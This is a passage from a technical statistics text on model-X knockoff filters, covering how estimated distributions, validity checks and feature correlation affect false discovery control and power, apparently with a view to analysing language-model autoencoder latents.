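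An estimate that understates the correlations is more dangerous. In the hostile-messages example, an analyst who believed insults and exclamation marks were uncorrelated would make a knockoff of pure noise for exclamation marks. A lasso shrinks the coefficient of insults, and it can recover some of the missing effect by giving weight to exclamation marks, which are correlated with insults, but not by giving weight to their knockoff.

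Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *When knockoffs fail*, found that estimated covariances can push the FDR well above its target. They simulated 500 observations of 500 Gaussian features on a three-dimensional grid and smoothed the values across the grid to make neighbours more alike. The response depended linearly on a tenth of the features. With little smoothing, Gaussian knockoffs controlled the FDR when the graphical lasso was used to estimate the covariances. As smoothing increased, the FDR rose further above the target, and the scores of the null features leaned towards positive values. The covariance estimate was the cause, because the features were Gaussian and knockoffs made with the true covariances gave almost perfectly symmetric null scores.

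The two sets of results are compatible, because a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours is weak. Candès and colleagues also found that the FDR stayed under control on real genetic variants, even when they deliberately mis-set the covariance estimator so that the average correlation varied by a factor of about 13. But they had first thinned the variants until no two had an estimated correlation above 0.5.

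Getting the shape of the distribution wrong can do as much damage. In *Deep Knockoffs*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) ran the filter at $q=0.1$ on 150 or 200 observations of 100 features, 30 of which affected a linear response. Gaussian knockoffs, with covariances estimated from 10,000 other observations, controlled false discoveries on simulated genotypes and on one mixture of Gaussians, but failed "quite spectacularly" on two other distributions. One was a multivariate $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which often produces extreme values. In the other, 30 randomly chosen features in each observation shared a single normally distributed value and the remaining 70 were zero. Any two of these features have a correlation of only 0.29, although they depend on each other strongly. This second distribution is closer to an autoencoder's latents than any Gaussian is, because most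 of its values are exactly zero.

The response was linear in both failures, but they don't contradict the theorem that matching two moments is enough when the response is linear. The theorem covers least squares and the debiased lasso as the sample grows. Romano and colleagues instead scored features by ridge regression, which shrinks every coefficient without setting any to zero, and they had only as many observations as columns.

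### Mixtures of Gaussians

A single covariance matrix can hide strong dependence. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8 in half of the texts and −0.8 in the other half. Over all the texts their correlation is zero, so the Gaussian recipe treats them as unrelated.

Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, show how to make knockoffs for a mixture, in which each observation comes from one of several Gaussian components. Component $k$ has its own mean $\mu_k$, covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ and share $\lambda_k$ of the data. For each observation $x$, the analyst draws a component at random with probabilities

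$$\Pr(K=k\mid x)=\frac{\lambda_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_m\lambda_m\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)},$$

and then applies the Gaussian recipe with that component's mean and covariances. Within a component, exchanging a feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the same holds for the mixture. The draw has to be random. Assigning each observation to its most probable component would break the swap property wherever the components overlap.

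They tested the method on a mixture of three Gaussians in 30 dimensions. Ten features affected a yes-or-no response, ten were null but correlated with the first ten, and ten were null and independent. At a target of 0.2, knockoffs from a fitted mixture gave an FDR of 0.18 over 40 repetitions. Knockoffs from a single Gaussian gave 0.56, because the pooled covariance matrix was nearly diagonal and the knockoffs of the correlated nulls scored close to zero. Romano and colleagues had no trouble with their mixture, in which all three components had positive correlations between neighbours that remain after pooling.

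A Gaussian mixture can approximate any continuous distribution, given enough components and enough data to fit them. For 512 latents, each component has 131,328 variances and covariances. Under a standard criterion that weighs fit against the number of parameters, the best mixtures for three real data sets had 9, 15 and 25 components. Adding components does not solve the problem of zeros, because a Gaussian draw is practically never exactly zero.

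### Learning the dependence with networks and regressions

Romano and colleagues avoid choosing a family of distributions. They train a neural network to turn each observation, together with some random noise, into a knockoff. Training requires a measure of how far the result is from having the swap property, and they use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ through a similarity function $k$:

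$$D(P,Q)=\mathbb E\,k(Z,Z')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(Z,V)+\mathbb E\,k(V,V').$$

Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $V$ and $V'$ from $Q$. If similarity falls off with distance like a Gaussian curve, $D$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The training loss is

$$D\big[(X,\tilde X),(\tilde X,X)\big]+D\big[(X,\tilde X),(X,\tilde X)_{\mathrm{swap}(A)}\big],$$

where the random set $A$ includes each feature with probability one half. Its expected value is zero exactly when the knockoffs are valid. A further penalty keeps each knockoff different from its original, since exact copies would otherwise be a perfect and useless solution.

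Trained on 10,000 observations, these networks controlled the FDR on both distributions where Gaussian knockoffs had failed. Their knockoffs for the sparse distribution were still measurably imperfect. Training may also stop far from the minimum of the network's loss, and Huang and Janson (2019) note in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* that generators of this kind have no theoretical guarantee.

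Blain and colleagues got poor results from deep generators. With as many observations as features, a classifier could clearly distinguish the knockoffs from the originals once there were more than 100 features. With 500 features, even 2,000 observations did not help. However, that is only four observations per feature, while Romano and colleagues had a hundred. Deep generators may work better for a language model's latents than these results suggest, because unlabelled texts are plentiful.

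Blain and colleagues generate knockoffs with one regression per feature. They fit a lasso that predicts the feature from all the others and from the knockoffs already made, then add to each prediction a residual from a randomly chosen observation. They prove that, for Gaussian features, the draws approach the correct conditional distribution as the sample grows, provided the regressions become accurate. This method suits latents poorly because a latent's residuals are tiny when it is inactive and large when it is active, and choosing residuals at random mixes the two.

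Blain and colleagues also offer a faster version that leaves out the earlier knockoffs, so that all the regressions can run in parallel. It tries to match only the distribution of each feature given the others, which is not enough for the swap property, as *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) also stresses. They consider the shortcut reasonable when features depend strongly on one another, and in their simulations it gave nearly the same results as the full version. But in the two-feature example, at a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the knockoffs has a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the originals. The shortcut probably does better when each feature has many neighbours, as on their smoothed grid.

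### Exact knockoffs within a family

An analyst who has a formula for the joint density of the features can build exact knockoffs without assuming the features are Gaussian. The sequential method of Candès and colleagues requires a new conditional distribution at every step, but a sampler can avoid this by proposing a value and accepting or rejecting it according to a ratio of densities. Nobody has a formula for the joint density of a language model's latents, and fitting one to data reintroduces estimation error.

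Huang and Janson developed conditional knockoffs, which an analyst draws given a sufficient statistic. Conditioning on this statistic removes the unknown parameters. For example, suppose that latents are independent and each is either on or off, at an unknown rate. Given that a latent is on for 100 of 1,000 reviews, every arrangement of those 100 is equally likely, whatever the rate. The analyst can therefore make a valid knockoff by randomly shuffling the latent's column, without estimating the rate. Shuffling failed in Barber and Candès's simulation because their features were correlated, not independent as in this example.

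For Gaussian features with unknown means and covariances, the knockoffs must reproduce the sample means and covariances exactly, not just on average. If the table has more than twice as many rows as columns, the analyst can do this by centring the columns, drawing the directions in $U$ at random and applying the fixed-X formula. Unlabelled texts count towards the rows. Unlike fixed-X knockoffs, these knockoffs allow any response and any feature statistic. In Huang and Janson's simulations, they often lost almost no power compared with knockoffs made from the true distribution. But they don't guarantee control of false discoveries if the features are not Gaussian.

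### Comparing features with their knockoffs

Before any elaborate test, the analyst should compare the mean, variance, share of zeros and largest values of each feature with those of its knockoff, and then check the covariances. Any two knockoffs should have the same covariance as their original features, and so should either feature and the knockoff of the other. All of these checks should use observations that the generator did not train on.

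The next step is to train a classifier to tell the original features from the knockoffs. Blain and colleagues label rows of original features 0 and rows of knockoffs 1, then measure how often the classifier identifies held-out rows correctly. Accuracy above 50% means the two distributions differ, so the swap property doesn't hold. The classifier must be flexible enough to use relations between features, because a linear one can't detect a wrong covariance when the means agree.

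This classifier test ignores which knockoff belongs to which observation. Blain and colleagues took valid knockoffs and shuffled half of them between observations. The classifier's task was unchanged, but the filter no longer controlled the FDR at a target of 5%. They therefore add a second check, which finds the one-to-one matching of originals and knockoffs with the smallest total distance. If this matching differs from the actual pairing, they conclude that the swap property fails. That conclusion is too strong, because when features are independent, fresh draws from the same distribution are valid knockoffs even though they are no closer to their own observations than to any others.

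A test with swapped pairs checks the pairing directly. The analyst splits the observations into two halves, leaves each list $(x,\tilde x)$ of features and knockoffs unchanged in the first half, and swaps a random set of features with their knockoffs in each list in the second. If the swap property holds, no classifier can distinguish the halves better than chance. Instead of using a classifier, Romano and colleagues compare the halves with several distance measures. One is the share of lists whose nearest neighbour comes from the same half, which should be about 50%.

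A check that swaps every feature at once can miss invalid knockoffs. If the knockoffs are fresh observations from the true distribution, independent of the originals, then $(X,\tilde X)$ and $(\tilde X,X)$ have the same distribution, so they pass. In the hostility example, swapping only exclamation marks would reveal the problem, because insults would then be paired with a column of exclamation marks they don't correlate with. The table shows what each check can detect, given enough data and a flexible classifier.

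| Fault in the knockoffs | Column by column | Originals against knockoffs | All features swapped | Random set swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of zeros | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Right columns, wrong dependence among the knockoffs | Misses | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Valid knockoffs shuffled between observations | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |

A classifier may need many rows to detect a bad knockoff. In the earlier example, a null latent is active on 10% of reviews and its knockoff on 5%. In 1,000 reviews, the two columns have about 100 and 50 active entries, so a simple count reveals the error. But a classifier judges one row at a time, and the best possible one would be right only 52.5% of the time. It would take about 1,600 test rows for that accuracy to be two standard errors above chance. If the knockoff were active on 9% of reviews, the best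 classifier would need about 40,000. Blain and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rose with sample size for every generator except their own, probably because the classifier had more rows to learn from. An accuracy near 50% on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the knockoffs are valid, particularly since small errors add up over observations in the bound of Barber and colleagues.

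Knockoffs that fail a test may still control the FDR. For example, a classifier would easily distinguish Gaussian knockoffs from the real binary mutations, but these knockoffs worked well on the HIV data.

### Simulating a response on the real features

A more direct check measures the error rate itself. The analyst keeps the real features and their knockoffs, picks perhaps 50 features, and generates an artificial response from those and independent noise, so all the other features are null. The analyst then runs the whole procedure on this response and calculates the FDP exactly. Averaging the FDP over many simulated responses shows whether it stays near the target. If the FDP has a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred independent repetitions determine the average to within about 0.02.

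Candès and colleagues ran this kind of simulation with 29,258 genetic variants from 14,708 people and responses that depended on 60 of the variants. They set aside 1,000 people for choosing which variants to test, split the others into ten groups, and re-estimated the feature distribution for each group. Repeating the simulation on the same people's data would have missed the variation between samples of people. With a language model, the analyst can collect new texts for every repetition.

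Blain and colleagues applied the same idea to brain scans, with 1,556 observations of 1,000 brain regions for each of seven tasks. To get realistic effects, they fitted a lasso to one task and used its coefficients to simulate a linear response on the scans from another. Across the 42 ordered pairs of tasks, Gaussian knockoffs led to excessive false discovery proportions with all five selection procedures they tried, while the regression-based knockoffs restored control. Consistent with these results, a classifier distinguished originals from knockoffs with 95% accuracy for the Gaussian version and 51% for the regression-based one.

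The brain scans also show why knockoffs need to be checked on real features. Blain and colleagues had chosen one level of smoothing in their grid simulation to match the local correlations in such scans. Gaussian knockoffs controlled the FDR at that level but did not control it on the scans themselves.

Passing this check shows only that the knockoffs work for the kinds of response that the analyst simulated. In the earlier example where $X_2$ depends on the square of $X_1$, Gaussian knockoffs would pass with a simulated response linear in $X_1$ but fail with one that depends on $X_1^2$. The analyst should therefore include squares, thresholds and products of features among the simulated responses, and use the same feature statistic as in the real analysis. The analyst can try several generators this way because the simulations do not use the real labels. Choosing the generator that yields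 the most discoveries on the real labels, however, would violate the condition that knockoffs depend only on the features.

### Repeating the draw

Knockoffs are random, so a second set from the same generator can lead to a different list of selected features. Candès and colleagues ran the filter ten times, with new knockoffs each time, on genetic data from 4,913 people with and without Crohn's disease. The runs selected 18 groups of neighbouring variants on average, and 38 different groups in all. Five groups appeared in every run and eleven in only one. A later study with about ten times as many people confirmed four of the five groups that appeared in every run and four of the eleven that appeared only once.

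The selection frequencies are worth reporting because a single run does not show that half of the list might change in another draw. They do not measure validity, because if the generator fails to reproduce a dependence, every draw has the same flaw and the same null feature can appear in all ten lists. The analyst should also decide which draw will supply the official list before looking at the results, because the guarantee does not cover a choice made afterwards.

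### Gene regulation and unmeasured causes

Even perfect knockoffs can produce a list of discoveries that disagrees with outside evidence. *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024) used model-X knockoffs to infer which genes regulate others from gene expression measurements. The researchers compared the discoveries with independent evidence, including chromatin immunoprecipitation, which finds where a regulatory protein binds to DNA. The share of false discoveries was higher than the reported rate, even after the researchers adjusted their estimates for true links missing from the evidence. They concluded that unmeasured confounding was a major cause of the excess.

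A confounder is an unmeasured cause of both the feature and the response. Suppose a hidden factor $H$ drives genes $X_1$ and $Y$, so that each equals $H$ plus its own independent noise, and $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The correlation between $X_1$ and $Y$ is then 0.5, and no other measured gene accounts for it. $X_1$ is therefore non-null, and selecting it is correct as a claim about conditional dependence. A biologist would be wrong, however, to conclude from the selection that $X_1$ regulates $Y$. Better knockoffs would not prevent this mistake, because even perfect ones would lead to the same selection.

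Simulated responses can help distinguish confounding by hidden causes from bad knockoffs. When the analyst generates the response from measured genes alone, there are no hidden causes, so an excess of false discoveries must come from the knockoffs or from how the analyst used them. If the false discovery rate stays within the target for simulated responses but not for the real one, confounding becomes the more likely explanation, although the real response may instead depend on the genes in a way that no simulation included.

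Experiments that disturb genes directly give stronger evidence. If researchers assign the interventions at random, a hidden factor cannot explain an association between an intervention and a gene's expression. *Distilling direct effects via conditional differential gene expression analysis* applies knockoffs to thousands of interventions on genes and compares the results with STRING, a database of protein interactions.

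## How correlation between features lowers power

If the knockoffs are exact, correlation between features does not push the FDR above its target, because the swap property allows for any amount of correlation and the signs of the null features' scores are still fair coin flips. But correlation does make the filter find fewer of the features that matter. *GRIP2* (2026), which proposes a new way to score features with a neural network, compares several such methods on features with correlations of up to 0.8. All of them controlled the FDR, but the existing methods lost power as the correlation grew, most sharply above 0.6. *Differentially Private Model-X Knockoffs via Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2025) studies a version of knockoffs that protects the privacy of the people in the data, and likewise finds that stronger correlation mainly reduces power.

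### Knockoffs that resemble their originals

Suppose that every pair of features has the same correlation $\rho$, as a simple model of a cluster of similar latents. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is then $1-\rho$. Since $2\Sigma-S$ must not have a negative eigenvalue, an analyst who gives every feature the same $s$ cannot make it larger than $2(1-\rho)$. The knockoffs that differ most from their originals have

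$$s=\min\big(1,\;2(1-\rho)\big),$$

and each feature's correlation with its own knockoff is $1-s$. This correlation is zero up to $\rho=0.5$, but reaches 0.8 at $\rho=0.9$ and 0.98 at $\rho=0.99$.

*Decorrelation Before Variable Selection* (Nouraie and Muller, 2026) explains how correlation lowers the power of fixed-X knockoffs. The filter tests a feature using the difference between its column and its knockoff's, and the squared length of this difference is only $2s_j$. The coefficient estimate from this difference has variance $2\sigma^2/s_j$, which is $10\sigma^2$ at $\rho=0.9$ and $100\sigma^2$ at $\rho=0.99$. The analyst therefore needs ten times as many observations at 0.99 as at 0.9 to get the same precision. With many features, ordinary least squares on the original features alone has almost the same variances, so most of this loss comes from the correlation rather than the knockoffs.

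Nouraie and Muller prove that, in a linear model with more observations than features, any fixed linear transformation that makes correlated features uncorrelated before testing must change the meaning of the coefficients, make the noise dependent, or discard information. For example, if an analyst replaces each feature with the part of it that earlier features do not explain, the coefficients refer to different quantities. In one of their examples, a null feature that comes between two important ones in the ordering has a coefficient of −0.375 after this transformation.

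### Rebuilding a true effect from knockoffs

*Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (Spector and Janson, 2020) showed that minimising the average correlation between features and their knockoffs can destroy the filter's power. Almost everyone who made knockoffs had tried to minimise this correlation for years. The standard method raises the entries of $S$ until they all equal 1 or $2\Sigma-S$ has a zero eigenvalue. A zero eigenvalue makes the joint covariance matrix of features and knockoffs singular, so some weighted sum of them never varies. For Gaussian features with variance 1, this happens whenever the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is 0.5 or less.

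With equal correlations of at least 0.5, the standard knockoffs satisfy

$$X_j+\tilde X_j=X_k+\tilde X_k$$

for every pair of features. In the hostile-messages example, the standard method gives each feature the lowest possible correlation with its own knockoff, 0.6, and $X_1-X_2+\tilde X_1-\tilde X_2$ then has zero variance.

Now suppose that insults raise the hostility rating and exclamation marks lower it by the same amount, so that $Y=X_1-X_2+\text{noise}$. Rearranging the equation above gives

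$$X_1-X_2=\tilde X_2-\tilde X_1,$$

so a regression on the two knockoffs fits the ratings exactly as well as the true model does. The lasso's penalty does not help, because the absolute coefficients add up to 2 in both models. If the lasso uses the originals, both features get large positive scores, and if it uses the knockoffs, both get large negative ones. Collecting more messages does not help, since the equation holds for every message.

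The coefficients need not cancel exactly. If they are 1 and −0.9, the combination $0.1X_1-0.9\tilde X_1+0.9\tilde X_2$ fits perfectly, and its absolute coefficients sum to 1.9, the same as in the true model. If both coefficients are 1, the lasso can eventually find the true model, because every equally good fit that uses the knockoffs has a larger sum of absolute coefficients.

A better feature statistic cannot solve this problem. Spector and Janson prove that, for either feature, the probabilities of a positive score when $Y=X_1-X_2+\text{noise}$ and when $Y=X_2-X_1+\text{noise}$ add up to at most 1. A statistic that favours the originals in one case must therefore favour the knockoffs in the other. A statistic could exploit the signs of the coefficients, but analysts rarely know them.

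With hundreds of features, many subsets have coefficients that nearly cancel. Spector and Janson use this to prove that power can tend to zero. Their theorem assumes Gaussian features with equal correlations of at least 0.5, coefficients drawn at random from an interval centred at zero, and a target FDR of at most 0.1. The number of features $p$ grows, and the number of observations may grow faster than $p$, but more slowly than $p^{2-\epsilon}$ for some positive $\epsilon$. Under these conditions, the average power of the standard knockoffs tends to zero for every statistic that treats the features alike regardless of their order, even if the analyst knows the form of the response. The theorem covers linear and probit regression, among other models. Every feature affects the response in this setting, but Spector and Janson explain that the exact distribution of the coefficients is not essential.

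### Choosing knockoffs for power

Spector and Janson propose choosing knockoffs that make it hard to reconstruct a feature from everything else. Minimum variance-based reconstructability (MVR) knockoffs minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^p\frac{1}{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(X_j\mid X_{-j},\tilde X)\big]},$$

where the variance in the denominator is the part of $X_j$ that the other features and all the knockoffs leave unexplained. The sum becomes very large if this part is close to zero for even one feature. Maximum entropy (ME) knockoffs instead make the joint distribution of features and knockoffs as spread out as possible. For Gaussian features, this means maximising the determinant of the joint covariance matrix.

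When many features have the same pairwise correlation $\rho$, both methods choose $s$ close to $1-\rho$. For $\rho\ge0.5$, this is half the standard value. The table compares the results for a large number of features. "Unexplained" is the share of a feature's variance that the other features and the knockoffs do not determine.

| $\rho$ | Correlation with own knockoff, standard | Unexplained, standard | Correlation with own knockoff, MVR or ME | Unexplained, MVR or ME |
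|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

MVR and ME knockoffs resemble the original features more closely than standard knockoffs do, but give more power. Spector and Janson simulated 500 Gaussian features, 50 of them non-null, at $q=0.1$. The non-null coefficients had random signs and sizes between 0.5 and 1, and the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.9. MVR and ME knockoffs matched or beat the standard ones at every correlation. At $\rho=0.4$, where the joint covariance matrix is not yet singular, they had more than twice the power of the standard ones when used with logistic ridge regression and 750 observations. Shrinking the standard $S$ by 1%, which removes the exact singularity, recovered only part of the lost power.

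For other covariance matrices, the advantage was sometimes as large as 100 percentage points. MVR and ME knockoffs also generally did better with random forests and DeepPINK on nonlinear responses. The standard knockoffs occasionally did better, usually by a small margin. The choice of $S$ matters less in some problems. *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) compares four ways of choosing $S$ when finding the terms of a differential equation. In one set of results, only one combination of settings lost any power.

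If the features are Gaussian and the response is linear, MVR knockoffs minimise the expected squared error of the least-squares coefficients for features and knockoffs together. Liu and Rigollet (2019), in *Power analysis of knockoff filters for correlated designs*, had already shown that how well the other variables determine each feature decides whether power approaches 1 and the FDR approaches 0. They also note that a few redundant features need not lower power much. If two features are identical and all the others are independent, the covariance matrix is singular, but in experiments the filter's power hardly changes.

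MVR and ME knockoffs take about as long to compute as the standard ones, so an analyst using the Gaussian recipe has little reason to prefer the standard ones. They also increased power substantially when Spector and Janson applied the recipe to non-Gaussian features. With a sampler that makes exact knockoffs for such features, they increased power for the debiased lasso, reduced it somewhat for ridge regression, and changed it little for the lasso.

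### When every fixed-X filter fails

Sometimes no choice of $S$ helps. Li and Fithian (2021) show in *Whiteout* that the fixed-X filter is equivalent to a procedure that starts by adding random noise to the least-squares coefficient estimates to make them uncorrelated. Without looking at the signs of these noisy estimates, the analyst ranks the features and guesses the sign of each coefficient. A feature's $W$ is positive if its noisy estimate has the guessed sign and negative otherwise. To select anything at $q=0.1$, the analyst needs about ten right guesses for every wrong one near the top of the ranking.

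The amount of noise depends on how the estimates are correlated. Suppose that $d$ estimates each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of $r$, so that their average has variance $(1+(d-1)r)/d$. If the noisy estimates are uncorrelated and have variances $v_1,\dots,v_d$, their average has variance $\sum_j v_j/d^2$. Adding independent noise cannot reduce the variance of the average, so

$$\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d v_j\;\ge\;1+(d-1)r.$$

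In an experiment that compares 1,000 treatments with one control group of the same size as each treatment group, $r$ is 0.5 because every comparison shares the random error in the control group's average. The noise variances must then average at least 500. The analyst can add less noise to a few favourite features, but only by adding more to the rest.

Li and Fithian prove that the power of every fixed-X filter can tend to 0 while the power of the Bonferroni correction tends to 1, even if the filter's statistic uses the true coefficients. This happens when the largest eigenvalue of the estimates' correlation matrix grows faster than $\log d$, its eigenvector is spread over most of the features, and the true effects are slightly larger than the Bonferroni correction needs to detect them. For a million treatments with $r=0.5$ and effects at the Bonferroni threshold, they also prove that no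 fixed-X filter can select more than 387 treatments on average at $q=0.05$, even if all million work.

Positive correlation among the features themselves is much less of a problem, because it makes the estimates negatively correlated. The simulations in *Whiteout* used 3,000 observations of 1,000 features, 30 of which mattered, and a target false discovery rate of 0.2. The table gives the power of each method. The "best possible" filter uses the true coefficients to compute its statistic, and both filters use the standard $S$.

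| What has pairwise correlations of 0.2 | Best possible filter | Practical filter | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coefficient estimates | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| The features | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

In the first row, the features have pairwise correlations of only about −0.001, so an analyst looking for highly correlated pairs would find none. But the sum of the thousand features has just 0.4% of the variance it would have if they were independent. This limits the entries of $S$ to an average of at most 0.008, so the average correlation between the knockoffs and their originals is at least 0.992. The same limit applies to Gaussian model-X knockoffs, although Li and Fithian's theorem does not cover them. A group of a thousand latents would have this structure if nearly every text activated exactly one of them.

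The reconstruction effect has a different cause in Li and Fithian's procedure. For equally correlated features and the standard $S$, the added noise is modest, but the information left for guessing the signs depends only on the sum of the coefficients. The analyst can see which coefficients are large but has to guess most of their signs without useful information. A different $S$ leaves more information for these guesses, but no choice of $S$ prevents the loss of power when many treatments are compared with one control.

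### Recognising lost power

When knockoffs nearly duplicate their originals, the two receive similar scores, and the $W$ values are close to zero. If a regression can instead reconstruct true effects from the knockoffs, many $W$ values are large but negative. Spector and Janson show this pattern in a simulation with 100 features, a correlation of 0.6, and 50 coefficients of 1 or −1. Even a few large negative values reduce power a lot. At $q=0.1$, knockoff+ needs at least 20 positive scores above the threshold if one negative score exceeds it in magnitude, and at least 30 if two do.

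Li and Fithian found many large negative scores in stock-market data. They tested whether the returns of 470 stocks, relative to the market, were related to the market's return on the previous day. At a target of 0.2, Benjamini-Hochberg selected 11 stocks and Bonferroni selected three, while the knockoff filter selected none in 26 of 30 runs. Nobody knows which of these stocks are predictable, so we can't tell from this example how many discoveries the filter missed.

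Weak effects and small samples can produce scores similar to those caused by correlation, so it helps to check for lost power before using the labels. The analyst can calculate how much of each feature's variation the other features and the knockoffs leave unexplained, and check whether $\Sigma$ has an eigenvalue close to zero. The simulated responses used to check the FDR can also measure power if their coefficients include both positive and negative values. The analyst should choose $S$ at this stage, along with the generator, rather than by comparing the lists of features selected using the real labels. When correlation is strong, the data may not determine a single set of true features, or it may be better to test groups of features.

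### Low power with an estimated distribution

Low power can make errors in the knockoffs more damaging if the analyst has estimated the feature distribution, even though an empty list contains no false discoveries. This is an argument from how the threshold works, not an experimental finding.

Suppose that ten null features have such poor knockoffs that their scores are always positive and larger than those of all the other null features. If 100 features that matter score higher still, knockoff+ at $q=0.1$ selects about 121 features, of which about 21 (17%) are false. Now suppose that correlation reduces the scores of the 100 important features until they are no larger than those of ordinary null features. The ten features with poor knockoffs then rank highest, with no negative scores among them. The estimated false discovery proportion is $1/10$, which just meets the target, so the filter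 selects those ten and often nothing else, and nearly all of its selections are false. A few large negative scores from the reconstruction effect would usually prevent this, but only because the filter would then select nothing.

In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) reach the compatible theoretical conclusion that the filter tolerates errors in the feature distribution better when the scores separate important features from null ones more clearly. The reconstruction effect can also violate their condition that important features rarely have very negative scores.

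Choosing knockoffs for power may also reduce this risk. When Spector and Janson estimated the covariances from the same data that the filter used, MVR and ME knockoffs controlled the FDR better than the standard ones, especially when there were many features relative to observations. Their theory had not predicted this, and they do not claim it holds in general.

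## When correlated features leave the true set undefined, and testing groups instead

Collecting more data can make up for low power, but no amount of data can show which features matter when they are so closely related that several different sets of them fit the joint distribution of features and response equally well. The analyst then has to test whether groups of features matter instead.

### Exact duplicates

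Suppose that $X_2=X_1$ in every message and a model uses only $X_1$, so the response is $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$. Which features matter depends on the definition. If they are the features the model uses, the set is $\{1\}$. If they are the non-null features, the set is empty, because exact duplicates are both null. A third definition uses a Markov blanket, which is a minimal set of features that, once known, makes the response independent of the rest. Both $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ are Markov blankets here.

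A model that used only $X_2$, or the average of the two features, would produce identical data. No procedure that uses only observed features and responses can distinguish these models, but a researcher can do so by ablating each feature in the running model.

The knockoff filter selects neither duplicate. $X_1$ correlates perfectly with $X_2$, so a valid knockoff of $X_1$ must too. That makes the knockoff a third copy, and its score equals the original's. If another procedure selected $X_1$, the selection would count toward the FDR as a false discovery, even though the model uses $X_1$.

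The same thing can happen without duplicates. Candès and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent Gaussian features, $X_3=X_1-X_2$, and the response is $X_1+X_2$ plus noise. Any two of the features determine the third, so all three are null and any two form a Markov blanket. Adding even a little independent noise to $X_3$ makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ non-null and leaves $X_3$ null. They advise readers not to let such subtleties distract them.

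The set of non-null features depends on which feature gets the noise, so adding noise doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If $X_1$ gets it, the non-null features are $X_2$ and $X_3$. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, prove more generally that when there are several Markov blankets, adding a little noise to every feature outside any one of them makes it the only Markov blanket.

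Importance scores do not solve this problem. Wang and Wang consider scores that depend only on the joint distribution of features and response, and that change only slightly when that distribution does. They also require that, when there is just one Markov blanket, the score is zero for features outside it and at least as large as a standard measure of conditional dependence for features inside it. They prove that no score can meet these requirements for a feature that belongs to some Markov blankets but not all, because one tiny change to the distribution would force its score to zero and another would force it well above zero.

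### When the true set is unique

Wang and Wang also prove that a feature is non-null exactly when it belongs to every Markov blanket. The blanket is unique if and only if the non-null features form one. With duplicates, the set of non-null features is empty and leaves the response unexplained, so it is not a blanket.

A sufficient condition is the intersection property. For any separate sets of features $A$, $B$ and $C$,

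$$Y\perp A\mid (B,C)\ \text{ and }\ Y\perp B\mid (A,C)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Y\perp (A,B)\mid C.$$

If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both null, this property lets the analyst discard them together without losing information about the response. Repeating this step removes all the null features and leaves the unique Markov blanket. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023) note in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* that a strictly positive density guarantees the property. This means that if each feature can take a certain value on its own, the features can take those values together. Gaussian features satisfy this unless their covariance matrix is singular.

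A full dictionary of latents does not satisfy this condition, because there are many more latents than activations and most combinations of values can never occur. Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem with the vectors assigned to words by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. There were more vectors than dimensions, so a word could have several Markov blankets. They treated two words as independent if their vectors were at right angles after removing what the other vectors explain. In that setting, they proved that all of a word's blankets contain the same information about it.

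Some autoencoders keep a fixed number $k$ of latents active at each position in a text. If the analyst records only whether each latent is active, the columns always add up to $k$. Each column can then be computed from the others, so every latent is null. Bhaduri, Ma and Janson (2025), in *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses*, study features with a constant sum, such as the shares of different microbes in the gut, and point out that every test of conditional independence has no power on them. They instead define the important features by the Markov blanket, show that it is unique under mild conditions, and build tests from hypotheses about pairs of features.

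### Near-duplicates and sample size

If the correlation $\rho$ between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is below 1, even slightly, and both are Gaussian, the true set is well defined. It may still be out of reach. In a linear regression with noise variance 1 and features of variance 1, the coefficient of $X_1$ has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}$. For a coefficient of 0.1 to lie three standard errors from zero, the analyst needs

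$$n=\frac{(3/0.1)^2}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{900}{1-\rho^2}.$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 4,700 |
| 0.99 | 45,000 |
| 0.999 | 450,000 |

An analyst with 10,000 labelled texts could separate the features at a correlation of 0.9 but not at 0.99. When critics objected that knockoffs have no power for nearly identical genetic variants, Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2019) replied in *Rejoinder* that this reflects the "fundamental undecidability of the question that was asked" and not a fault of the method. The question is undecidable for exact duplicates, but it does have an answer for near-duplicates, and the analyst can work out beforehand whether the available data are enough to find it.

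### Noisy and missing features

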